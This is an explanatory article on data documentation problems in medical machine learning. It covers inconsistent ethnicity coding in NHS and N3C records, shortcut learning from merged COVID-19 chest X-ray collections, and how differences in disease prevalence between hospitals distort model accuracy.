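A dictionary entry that reads only "ethnicity" does not distinguish between a patient's own answer, a receptionist's guess and a value assigned by software. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know who chose the category, from which list, on what date, and whether someone copied it from an older record. Razieh and colleagues note that NHS records do not show whether an entry was self-reported, so a better dictionary written today could not show how past entries were obtained.

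### Reducing 489 codes to six groups

General practices can record ethnicity in SNOMED CT, a detailed vocabulary of clinical terms. It had 489 ethnicity codes in the English data, and practices had used 255 of them. Many of these codes name a region, 60 refer to a language and five to a religion. NHS England maps the codes to 19 categories, which researchers usually reduce to five or six groups.

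Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues could not trace the method used to translate the codes into 19 categories, and some of the results are questionable. For example, a code for "Asian and Chinese" was placed under "any other ethnic group". The program available in the secure data environment for reducing the categories further put Chinese people and Gypsy or Irish Travellers under "Other". The 2001 census also counted Chinese people as "Other", but the 2011 and 2021 censuses counted them as Asian and Travellers as White.

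Andrews and colleagues, working in OpenSAFELY, counted Travellers as White. Merging the broad ethnicity columns from these two projects would put the same community in two groups. Hospital records still use the 2001 categories, which have no code for Travellers or Arabs.

Broad groups also make the data look more consistent than they are. If a person is recorded as "African" in one dataset and "any other Black background" in another, the conflict disappears once both are grouped as "Black". Razieh and colleagues found overall agreement with the census of 86.4–92.4% using 18 categories and 93.3–96.4% using five. Agreement was higher with five because they omit detail on which the records disagreed.

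Combining ethnic groups can hide medically important differences. In its guidance for analysts, the Office for National Statistics gives the example of stroke, which is most common among Bangladeshi people, while Indian and Pakistani people have rates similar to other groups. A model that often missed strokes in Bangladeshi patients could pass an audit that combined all three groups as "South Asian".

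### Race and ethnicity in N3C

Cook and colleagues compared N3C's harmonised race column with the original values that 56 institutions sent for 6.5 million patients. Race was missing for 11.3% of patients, and the institutions marked it as missing in 29 ways, most often with a zero. A fifth of N3C's race data did not conform to the standard, and these patients accounted for over half of that fifth.

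Hispanic patients in N3C were especially likely to lack a standard race category. The American standard treats race and Hispanic ethnicity as separate questions, but some health systems combine them and offer "Hispanic or Latino" as a race. After harmonisation, 51.7% of Hispanic patients had no standard race category, so an analyst who deleted everyone without one would lose more than half of them.

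White was the only standard race category that all 56 sites supplied, and five sites had no separate ethnicity field. At sites using the PCORnet data model, 93.1% of ethnicity data met the standard, compared with 50.8% at sites using ACT.

Outright translation errors affected 0.6% of patients. Black patients made up 45.6% of those affected but only 14.8% of the database. The harmonised data had 18,885 people under "Black" instead of the standard label, "Black or African American", so a researcher who searched for the standard label would miss them.

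Cook and colleagues found these errors because N3C had kept the original values, but they could not find out how each institution had collected those values because N3C had promised the institutions anonymity.

### How wrong labels hide a model's bias

Suppose a model misses 10% of cases of a disease in group A and 20% in group B. Of the cases recorded as B, 30% are really A, and of those recorded as A, 5% are really B. An audit of 1,000 recorded cases from each group would find:

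| Recorded group | Really A | Really B | Total missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 cases, 95 missed | 50 cases, 10 missed | 105 | 10.5% |
| B | 300 cases, 30 missed | 700 cases, 140 missed | 170 | 17% |

The gap appears to be 6.5 percentage points when it is really 10. The model is as unfair as before, but each recorded group now contains some people from the other, which pulls the two miss rates together. If a is the share of recorded A cases that are really B, and b is the share of recorded B cases that are really A, then:

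observed gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

With error rates of 5% and 30%, a true gap of 10 would appear as 10 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 6.5. An auditor who knew both rates could recover the true gap by dividing 6.5 by 0.65. The auditor could estimate the rates by, for example, comparing a sample of records with census answers. Without a correction, the auditor would also need a little over twice as many cases to distinguish the smaller gap from chance.

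The formula assumes that a wrong label is unrelated to whether the model misses the case. This may be false, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have both a guessed ethnicity and too little medical history for the model to work well. The observed gap could then be smaller or larger than the formula predicts.

An error rate of 30% is realistic. In at least one NHS source, about 30% of the people recorded in one of the two main Black categories gave a different answer in the census. Many of them probably chose another Black category, though, so an audit using broad groups would be less affected.

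The problem could be much worse in the "Other Black" category. If only 19% of its cases were correctly labelled and the rest had the lower miss rate of 10%, the audit would find a miss rate of 11.9%. Few auditors would investigate this, because it is barely above group A's 10.5%.

### Choosing between conflicting records

Most analyses need one ethnicity per person, so when a person's records differ, someone has to decide which to use. The Office for National Statistics gives the example of a patient recorded as Indian three times and then, most recently, as "Other Asian". NHS England uses the most recent entry, which would make this patient "Other Asian". The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities uses the most frequent entry in the hospital records, which would make the patient Indian.

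| Rule | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | Newer categories and changes in how people describe themselves | One late mistake overrides a correct history |
| Most frequent | Long-standing answers | Counts copied guesses repeatedly and can end in a tie |
| Self-report first | The patient's own description | Needs a record of who answered |

Razieh and colleagues found that the most frequent entry agreed better with the census, particularly for Irish, Mixed and "other" categories. However, ties left 5.6% of people in the practice records without an ethnicity, compared with 0.3% when using the most recent entry. The census comparison excluded those people, so part of the better agreement may come from leaving out the hardest cases.

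Andrews and colleagues recommend using each patient's most recent ethnicity entry because it is quicker to compute and matched the most frequent entry for 98.7% of patients. But the two rules disagreed for 16.0% of patients most recently recorded as Mixed, compared with 0.5% of those most recently recorded as White. For a fairness audit, the most frequent entry seems the better choice, with the most recent one used to break ties. Running the audit under both rules would show whether the choice affects the results.

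The rule used to combine a person's ethnicity records can greatly change the size of a group. In *Exploring ethnicity dynamics in Wales*, Akbari, Torabi and colleagues (2024) tried four rules on records of 3.5 million people from 26 sources. The Mixed group was 1.3% of the population under both the most recent and the most frequent rules. It rose to 6.0% when they counted anyone with two different recorded groups as Mixed, while the Asian group fell from 3.2% to 2.1%. Under that rule, one clerical error is enough to classify someone as Mixed, so a dictionary for the merged file has to state which rule produced the ethnicity column.

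Prioritising self-reported ethnicity makes the most sense for most audits, but nobody can apply that rule to existing NHS records. It would also be wrong for some questions. If staff treat patients differently because of their appearance, the ethnicity that staff assumed may be more relevant than the patient's own answer.

The Office for National Statistics suggests that the health service might do better to collect ethnicity once, use it across datasets and update it periodically. If the service also recorded who gave the answer, it could then prioritise self-reported ethnicity.

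### Small groups and privacy

When categories are detailed, a rare ethnicity combined with an age and a town may be enough to identify someone. Detailed categories also create small groups, which are hard to test. Bangladeshi people, for example, make up about 1.1% of England's population, so a test set with 500 cases of a disease might include only five or six Bangladeshi people. One more missed case among them would raise their miss rate by almost 20 percentage points.

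The risk of identifying people and the small size of some groups are good reasons to limit what researchers publish, but not to discard the detailed ethnicity codes. Razieh and colleagues published results for 18 categories after withholding any count below 10 and rounding the rest to the nearest five. The individual records can stay in a secure data environment. Small groups are also less of a problem in national data, where a group that makes up 0.1% of 60 million people has 60,000 members. A hospital testing a model on its own patients may have to combine groups, and should report which ones. The Office for National Statistics advises against combining all ethnic minorities into one group because they differ too much from one another.

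When Cook and colleagues did their analysis, N3C had placed all American Indian and Alaska Native patients under "Other". Tribes have legally recognised authority over data about their people, but the National Institutes of Health had not consulted them before building the database, and acknowledged that it ideally should have. Hiding the category protected the tribes' interests until a consultation in February 2022. In the meantime, researchers could not use N3C to check whether a model worked for these patients, who had suffered disproportionately from COVID-19.

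## COVID-19 X-ray collections assembled from public sources

N3C's staff can trace every record to the hospital that sent it. This is often impossible with the chest X-ray collections that researchers assembled in 2020, because many of the images had passed through several public files.

COVID-19 tests were scarce early in the pandemic, but most hospitals had an X-ray machine, so many research groups tried to train models to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. Training such a model requires X-rays of people with and without the disease. Most groups had no access to hospital images, so they took COVID-19 images from new public collections and healthy or pneumonia images from older ones.

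According to the survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, the most cited source of COVID-19 images was the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, which Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues had gathered from online publications and websites. For comparison images, many groups used a set of 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a study that combined 50 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with 50 images of healthy children from the Guangzhou set and reported 98% accuracy.

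Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, built a larger dataset, COVIDx, from five public collections. It had 13,975 images, of which only 358 showed COVID-19:

| Label in COVIDx | Patients | Where the images came from |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 266 | Cohen collection, COVID-19 Radiography Database and two small collections, Figure 1 and ActualMed |
| Other pneumonia | 5,538 | RSNA collection, and some from the Cohen collection |
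| Normal | 8,066 | RSNA collection only |

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had prepared its collection for a pneumonia-detection contest, using older images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Wang and colleagues named all their sources, published the code that assembled the dataset and warned that their model was not ready for use. COVIDx later grew to cover 16,656 patients from at least 51 countries, according to *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021).

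### How a model can learn the source instead of the disease

In the original COVIDx, all of the normal images and none of the COVID-19 images came from the RSNA collection. A model could therefore separate the two groups perfectly by recognising RSNA images, without detecting any disease. Training adjusts a model to match the labels, regardless of which image features it uses to do so.

A spurious correlation is an association that comes from how researchers gathered the data, not from the disease. It becomes a shortcut if a model uses it to make predictions. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes datasets like these as close to the worst possible case, because any consistent difference between the files also distinguishes people with COVID-19 from people without it.

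If the letter marking the patient's left side has one typeface in the COVID-19 file and another in the healthy file, a model that has learned only to recognise the typeface will get every test image from those two files right. At a hospital that uses one typeface for everyone, it will give every patient the same answer. Weaker associations can also mislead a model, for example if one hospital has a higher share of cases than another.

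DeGrave and colleagues trained models on COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection and other images from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. To find out why, the researchers swapped the side markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images made the models more likely to predict COVID-19, and a marker typical of the NIH images had the opposite effect. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. The models may also have used real signs of disease, but the researchers concluded that these accounted for only a minority of their performance.

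### Recognising the source with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a model could identify the source of an X-ray without seeing most of the lungs. They used the Guangzhou children's X-rays, two large American collections (NIH and CheXpert), and 144 images from the Cohen collection. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels long, then blacked out a central square up to 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition model, to identify which of the four collections each image came from.

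Because the Cohen collection was so small, the researchers divided it into 11 groups and trained the model 11 times, each time testing it on the group they had left out of training. As far as the records allowed, they kept all images from the same doctor in one group. This made it harder for the model to succeed by recognising a particular hospital or machine.

The researchers measured the results by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image from one collection above a random image from another. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the largest black square, the AUC for distinguishing Cohen images from the others ranged from 0.928 for the NIH collection to 0.993 for the Guangzhou one. The researchers then evened out the contrast and trimmed the images to try to remove obvious clues, but with a smaller square the AUC still ranged from 0.921 to 0.974.

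With the largest square, the model correctly identified only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection. The AUC was still high, mainly because the model seldom mistook an image from another collection for a Cohen image.

In another experiment, also with the lungs hidden, Maguolo and Nanni trained the model to separate Cohen images from two of the other collections and tested it on the third. The AUC fell to 0.68 when the third collection was the NIH's and 0.62 when it was CheXpert. For the Guangzhou children it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers had divided the Cohen images. An AUC below 0.5 means the model usually ranked the children's images as more likely to show COVID-19 than the real COVID-19 images. The children's X-rays looked unlike either collection the model had learned to label "not COVID-19". Testing on an unfamiliar collection can therefore expose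 a shortcut, but the score may be a poor measure of how well the model detects disease.

Maguolo and Nanni point out that the black square also hid features that identify the source but are unrelated to disease, so they regard their results as a minimum for how well a model can recognise a source. The experiment shows that this shortcut was available but does not prove that any published model used it. Maguolo and Nanni recommend that anyone reporting results from the Cohen collection also report how well a model can identify the source, to show how much of the performance could come from outside the lungs.

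Cropping X-rays to the area around the lungs does not solve the problem either. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a model on cropped images, with COVID-19 cases from Germany and pneumonia cases from the NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from the same two sources but 0.38 on images from other sources. When the COVID-19 and pneumonia training images both came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. The researchers suspected that the models relied on the patients' ages or on traces of image processing, which cropping does not remove.

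### The 2021 review and "Frankenstein datasets"

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They searched for articles and preprints from January 1 to October 3, 2020, and found 2,212, or 2,150 without duplicates. They kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and 320 after reading the full texts. Pairs of reviewers then checked whether each paper described its methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work, and only 62 did.

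None of the 62 papers described a model fit for clinical use. The reviewers found a high risk of bias in 55 papers and could not rule it out in the other seven. In 48 papers, the researchers tested their model only on data from the source they had used for training. Thirteen reported external validation, which means testing a model on data from a different source.

In one of those thirteen, the researchers trained a model on two public collections and tested it on a third, without realising that the third already contained both. Roberts and colleagues call such collections "Frankenstein datasets", meaning datasets assembled from others and released under a new name. A researcher who combines several may end up with the same image in both the training and test data.

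Sixteen of the 62 papers used the Guangzhou children for comparison, often without mentioning their ages. Roberts told the University of Cambridge that a model trained on these images would be useful only for distinguishing children from adults.

The review probably missed some good models. It covers only the first nine months of 2020, and the reviewers excluded several papers from leading journals because they did not fully describe their methods. Public files were also only part of the problem, since 33 of the 62 papers used private data.

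Duplicate images make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of new images but has memorised every image in its training data. If 20% of the test images are copies of training images, its measured accuracy will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Copies are easy to miss if someone has resized or compressed them, because the files no longer match exactly.

Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, traced which collections contain parts of others. The largest, COVID-QU, includes both a small Italian collection called SIRM and the QaTa dataset, which already contains SIRM. The RSNA collection is a subset of the NIH's, so anyone who downloads both will get many images twice. Names don't reliably identify a collection, because some researchers call the Cohen collection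 the "Montreal database".

Even images directly from a hospital may be duplicates. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis* reports that some of its hospital images were already in COVIDx, because one of the hospitals had contributed to the Cohen collection.

### Testing COVIDx models on hospital patients

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) trained three published models on COVIDx to classify X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia. They used 3,027 COVID-19 images from a later version of the dataset, along with 4,347 images labelled pneumonia and 4,638 labelled normal. They tested the models on COVIDx's own test images, on 3,091 images from two other public collections, and on 1,369 images from Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England.

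| Model | Accuracy on COVIDx | Accuracy on the outside set | Accuracy in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

The Leeds results are even worse than they look, because COVID-19 accounted for 611 of the 1,369 images, and a model that always answered "COVID-19" would have been right 45% of the time. DarkCovidNet correctly identified an average of 46% of the images in each category, compared with 33% for random guessing, but that is still too poor for any hospital to use.

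Harkness and colleagues argue that the drop was too large to be explained by ordinary differences between hospitals alone. Doctors reviewed 500 maps of the areas that most influenced the models' predictions and found that the models often relied on bones and soft tissue.

Incorrect labels were another problem. COVIDx labelled an image "pneumonia" if the RSNA collection recorded a lung opacity, which is a cloudy area that can have many causes. Of the 4,305 RSNA images that COVIDx labelled this way, only 264 (6%) had a pneumonia label in the original NIH data. The NIH labels came from software that analysed radiologists' reports, so some of them may also be wrong. But many of the other images had NIH labels for different conditions, such as fluid around the lungs.

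COVIDx also made the task too easy because its group without pneumonia contained only normal X-rays, while the same group in the outside set included people with other lung diseases. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects a harder task and different labels as well as shortcuts, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. The Leeds result is more informative because the outside set again took its COVID-19 images from a different source than its other images.

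Harkness and colleagues also blame children's X-rays, which they traced almost entirely to the Radiography Database. However, at most 42 of their pneumonia training images came from outside the RSNA collection, so age probably explains little of this drop. Age would have mattered far more in studies that used the Guangzhou collection.

### What a record of each image would have revealed

A short record for each image could have exposed most of these failures before anyone trained a model:

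| Item in the record | Failure it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| Original file and patient code | The same image or patient in training and test data; all COVID-19 images coming from different files than the healthy ones |
| Age group | Adults with COVID-19 compared with small children |
| Scanner and later image processing | A model that could recognise a machine, a typeface or a compressed journal figure |
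| View | Sicker patients X-rayed from the front, often in bed, and others from the back |
| Basis of the diagnosis | "Pneumonia" that was only a cloudy area; "COVID-19" without a positive test |

A researcher could use such a record to count the images with each diagnosis by source, age group, scanner and view. If all the COVID-19 images share a value that none of the others have, the model can use that value as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The article by Wang and colleagues already contained enough information to check the sources of COVIDx, so publishing a record helps only if someone also checks it.

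Most of the other checks were impossible. Arias-Garzón and colleagues found that the Radiography Database gives no age, sex, place or date for its images. Of the COVID-19 collections they list, only BrixIA, from Italy, records which device took the images. The Cohen collection has ages and dates for many patients, but these are of little use if the healthy images come from a file that lacks them.

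A complete record would reveal a shortcut but could not always remove it. If all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the source from that of the disease. The best remedy is to collect both kinds of image at the same hospitals, on the same machines and over the same period. The two Valencia collections did not meet this standard, because one came from a single hospital and the other from several, in different years. Maguolo and Nanni cite an Italian team that trained on its own 250 COVID-19 and 250 healthy images and achieved an AUC of 0.80, which is lower than the results from merged files but much more credible.

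External validation helps detect shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work at many hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training and test data, a model can gain accuracy in both by detecting the patient's sex. Roberts and colleagues suggest also testing models on X-rays from before the pandemic, since any positive result on those must be wrong.

### Use of these collections in 2025 and 2026

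Researchers still use these collections, and some still combine them in the same way. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* (October 2025) merges two public collections into a new file called "dataset-1". In *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026), the COVID-19 images come from the Radiography Database, the tuberculosis images from another collection, and the normal, pneumonia and enlarged-heart images from the NIH. A model could therefore identify COVID-19 and tuberculosis by recognising which collection an image came from. *Enhanced Chest Disease Classification Using an Improved CheXNet Framework* (2025) covers the same five categories with images from three sources, and reports 99.95% accuracy for COVID-19 and 99.97% for tuberculosis, which is close enough to perfect to be a reason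 to check for shortcuts.

SayedElahl, Farouk and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis*, report 96.71% accuracy in detecting COVID-19, but they used the Guangzhou children's X-rays, which predate the pandemic, so none of the children had COVID-19. The researchers acknowledge the date and defend their choice by arguing that viral pneumonia looks similar to COVID-19 and that other studies have used the same images. But their result shows only how well the model recognises pneumonia in small children.

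Other researchers have become more careful. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) takes both its COVID-19 and its other pneumonia images from the Cohen collection, keeps each patient's images together when dividing the data, and states the collection's limitations. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review from June 2026, warns about poorly documented "remix" datasets and about taking images of different diagnoses from different sources.

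Missing documentation still limits even careful researchers. A 2026 review of 203 public medical imaging datasets found usable age data in only 135, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* removed duplicates and children's images from four public collections, but could not guarantee that no patient appeared in both the training and test data, because some images had no patient code.

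## An experiment in adding a second hospital's X-rays

In the COVID-19 collections, all the cases could come from one source and all the healthy images from another. Ordinary hospitals are less extreme because each has patients with and without a given disease, but the proportions differ. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether that difference in proportions is enough to harm a model. They trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital, added X-rays from a second, and checked whether the models performed better on X-rays from both hospitals.

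### Four datasets and nine labels

The researchers used four public datasets: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH collection from Maryland and PadChest from Spain. Each comes from a single hospital or health system, so the source of every image is known. The datasets use different lists of diagnoses, which the team reduced to seven shared conditions, "no finding" and "any of the seven". The table gives the share of images with some of these labels:

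| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| No finding | 34.8% | 9.0% | 53.7% | 36.1% |
| Images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |

Some of these gaps may come from labelling errors rather than differences between patients. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and it sometimes mistakes "no pneumonia" for pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. The sample had equal numbers of each label, so this figure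 does not apply to the datasets as a whole, but it is low enough to cast doubt on the prevalences.

For each label, Compton and colleagues trained a model on each hospital alone and on each pair of hospitals. All the models used DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, and the team repeated each training run three times. Four starting hospitals, three hospitals to add to each, and nine labels gave 108 comparisons. In each comparison, the team tested the one-hospital and two-hospital models on new patients from both hospitals. This favoured the two-hospital model because it had trained on images from both.

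The researchers divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease. They then compared the models by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. Average accuracy can make a useless model look good. For example, a model that always answered "no pneumonia" would be correct on 98.7% of the NIH images, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would miss every patient with pneumonia.

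### One hospital against two

Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). The two-hospital models also had more images to learn from, so the team repeated the experiment with training sets of equal size. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of comparisons, which suggests that some of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images.

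An earlier study by Zech and colleagues (2018) found that training on two sources improved average accuracy and AUC. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve for most patients while getting worse for a small group.

To find out why accuracy fell, Compton and colleagues considered a model that guessed from the hospital alone. It would predict disease for every image from the hospital with the higher prevalence and no disease for every image from the other. It would therefore be right only for sick patients at the high-prevalence hospital and healthy patients at the low-prevalence one. A model that partly relies on this shortcut should become more accurate for those two groups and less accurate for the rest. In 37 of the 47 comparisons, the accuracies changed this way. If a model had only learned more about the disease, there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to fall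 for any group.

Adding a second hospital's X-rays almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. The researchers suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so models rely less on the shortcut.

### How prevalence enters the prediction

The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a patient whose X-ray comes from a known source are:

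odds of disease = odds of disease at the source × evidence in the image

The evidence is the number of times more common such an image is among that source's patients with the disease than among those without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of disease = log-odds of prevalence at the source + log of the evidence in the image

The prevalence term is the same for every patient at a hospital, so it cannot help distinguish one patient there from another. But training rewards a network for estimating the total correctly, so a network that can identify which hospital an X-ray came from will do better if it also learns that hospital's prevalence.

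Suppose that a disease affects 20% of patients at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B, and that a patient at each has an X-ray that multiplies the odds by five:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 2% |
| Odds before the X-ray | 0.25 | 0.0204 |
| Log-odds before the X-ray | −1.39 | −3.89 |
| Log of the evidence | +1.61 | +1.61 |
| Log-odds after the X-ray | 0.22 | −2.28 |
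| Probability of disease | 56% | 9% |

If the model labels an X-ray "disease" whenever the probability is above 50%, it will detect the patient at Hospital A and miss the one at Hospital B, although their X-rays are equally suspicious. To pass the threshold, the evidence in an image must multiply the odds of disease by more than 4 at Hospital A and by more than 49 at Hospital B. In the COVID-19 collections where every case came from one source, no evidence in the image could have outweighed the prevalence term, because that term was infinite.

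Adding a second hospital's images can also make a model worse even if it learns no shortcut. A model trained only at Hospital A would give both patients a probability of 56%. If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of images, the prevalence in the merged data is 11%, and a model that cannot tell the hospitals apart will give both patients 38% and now miss them both.

This may account for some of the 47 declines. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, so a typical model misclassified 84% of the patients in its worst group. Compton and colleagues do not describe adjusting the threshold for rare diseases, and a lower threshold might have prevented some of these errors. They also found that, for most diseases, the lower the prevalence at the added hospital relative to the original one, the worse the effect on accuracy, which both explanations predict. The shortcut explains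 the 37 comparisons better, because a model that simply predicted disease less often would be more accurate for healthy patients at both hospitals.

### When it is right to use the source

Using the hospital to predict disease can be valid. If the prevalence at Hospital B really is 2%, then only about nine of every 100 patients there with such an X-ray have the disease, and 9% is the correct estimate. Doctors reason the same way when they consider how common a disease is in their area. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a hospital or scanner may also be associated with real differences in severity or referral. Forcing a model to ignore the source can therefore remove useful information along with a shortcut.

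The estimate of 9% leads to harm if the hospital applies the wrong threshold to it. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a missed case is no worse than a false alarm. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should act on any probability above 1/11, or about 9.1%. The patient at Hospital B, whose exact probability is 9.3%, would then get a follow-up test.

The model's estimate becomes wrong if the prevalence changes. Suppose an outbreak raises the prevalence at Hospital B from 2% to 20%. The patient's true probability is now 56%, but the model still gives 9%. Someone who knows both prevalences can correct this by adding the difference between their log-odds, 2.51, to the log-odds of the model's estimate. The correction works only if the disease looks the same on X-rays as before and the documentation gives the prevalence in the training data.

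If a new hospital's scanner produces images like Hospital A's, the model may give a patient there a 56% chance of having the disease, and if the images look more like Hospital B's, it may give 9%. Neither figure is based on how common the disease is at the new hospital, which the model has never learned.

Rafferty and Rajan tested what happens when a threshold chosen at one hospital is used at another. They trained a ResNet50 network on the NIH images to recognise six labels. On new NIH images, it correctly flagged an average of 81% of images that had a given label and correctly rejected 76% of those that did not. With the same thresholds on MIMIC-CXR, it flagged almost every image, including 99.9% of those with the label, and correctly rejected only 0.1% of those without it. The images or the labels must have differed between the datasets, because a difference in prevalence alone would not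 change how a fixed model classifies healthy patients.

### Recognising the source of an X-ray

A model can use an X-ray's source as a shortcut only if it can detect that source. Compton and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from the internal features of each of their disease models, which are the numbers the network computes from an image. The classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly for every model, even for hospitals the model had not been trained on. The same features predicted disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

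The team also trained networks specifically to recognise an image's source. A network given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image could distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. It could name the exact dataset 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

File formats may have contributed to this. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) report that they had to convert their NIH and PadChest images from PNG to JPG to match the other two datasets. JPG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and can leave traces that a network might detect. Compton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

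Dack and Dai worked with the same four datasets but tried to remove such clues. They took 100,000 images from each, gave them the same format and size, and kept each patient's images together when dividing the data into training and test sets. They then blacked out everything except the heart and lungs. ResNet50 still identified the source with an F1 score of 98.96 out of 100. An F1 score falls both when a model misses images from a dataset and when it assigns images from other datasets to it.

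Even white outlines of the organs on a black background gave a score of 88.6. Cutting the heart-and-lung images into patches and shuffling them lowered the score only to 96.1, but shuffling every pixel lowered it to 57.8. Dack and Dai conclude that the networks relied mainly on brightness and fine texture. Both are present throughout the image, so masking part of it will not hide the source.

Rafferty and Rajan's own source classifier had an F1 score of 0.993 out of 1. Their images still contained text markers, which may have made the task easier.

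Like Maguolo and Nanni's test with the lungs blacked out, these tests show only that a model could use the source, not that it does. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) demonstrated the problem with brain scans from six sites. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, features from a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans identified the site with a score of 0.948. The same network, untrained and with random weights, scored 0.956. The scans themselves, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored 0.95 without any network. Because the site can be identified from the scans alone, identifying it from a model's features is little evidence of what the model learned.

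Changing the source information and observing how the predictions change gives better evidence than a recognition test. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Compton and colleagues' comparison of the four groups is also stronger evidence, because it measures how the disease predictions changed.

### Medical foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to a particular task. These collections often combine images from many hospitals, so one might expect the source of each image to matter less.

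So far it has not solved the problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, studied models that analyse microscope images of tissue. Luu and Tuchinov (2026) report in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* that all ten models in that study strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 models and 34 centres and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy.

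The study also found that a model classified a clearly cancerous piece of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports a similar effect in controlled tests on whole slides, where information about the centre affected the classification when the centre and the diagnosis were correlated in the training data. Those tests used only two centres and two possible answers at a time, so they do not show how large the effect would be in a collection from dozens of hospitals.

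A model can also fail at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. Luu and Tuchinov tested eight ways of extracting features from 4,167 brain scans in 17 public datasets. They trained a simple classifier on 16 datasets to recognise the type of MRI scan, then tested it on the remaining one. Within a single dataset, the classifier could do this easy task with every set of features, but with most of them it failed on a new dataset. The features that separated one type of scan from another differed between datasets, so a rule learned from 16 datasets did not fit the remaining one.

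Two foundation models trained on scans of many parts of the body transferred well, while two trained specifically on brain scans did no better than an untrained network. The variety of the training images may therefore matter more than how closely they match the task, although four models are too few to settle this.

### Balancing the prevalence

The simplest remedy is to give both hospitals the same prevalence before training. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images without the disease from the hospital with the lower prevalence. If Hospital B supplies 1,000 images, 20 with the disease and 980 without, matching Hospital A's 20% means keeping all 20 images with the disease and only 80 without. The hospital alone then no longer predicts the disease, but this discards 90% of Hospital B's images.

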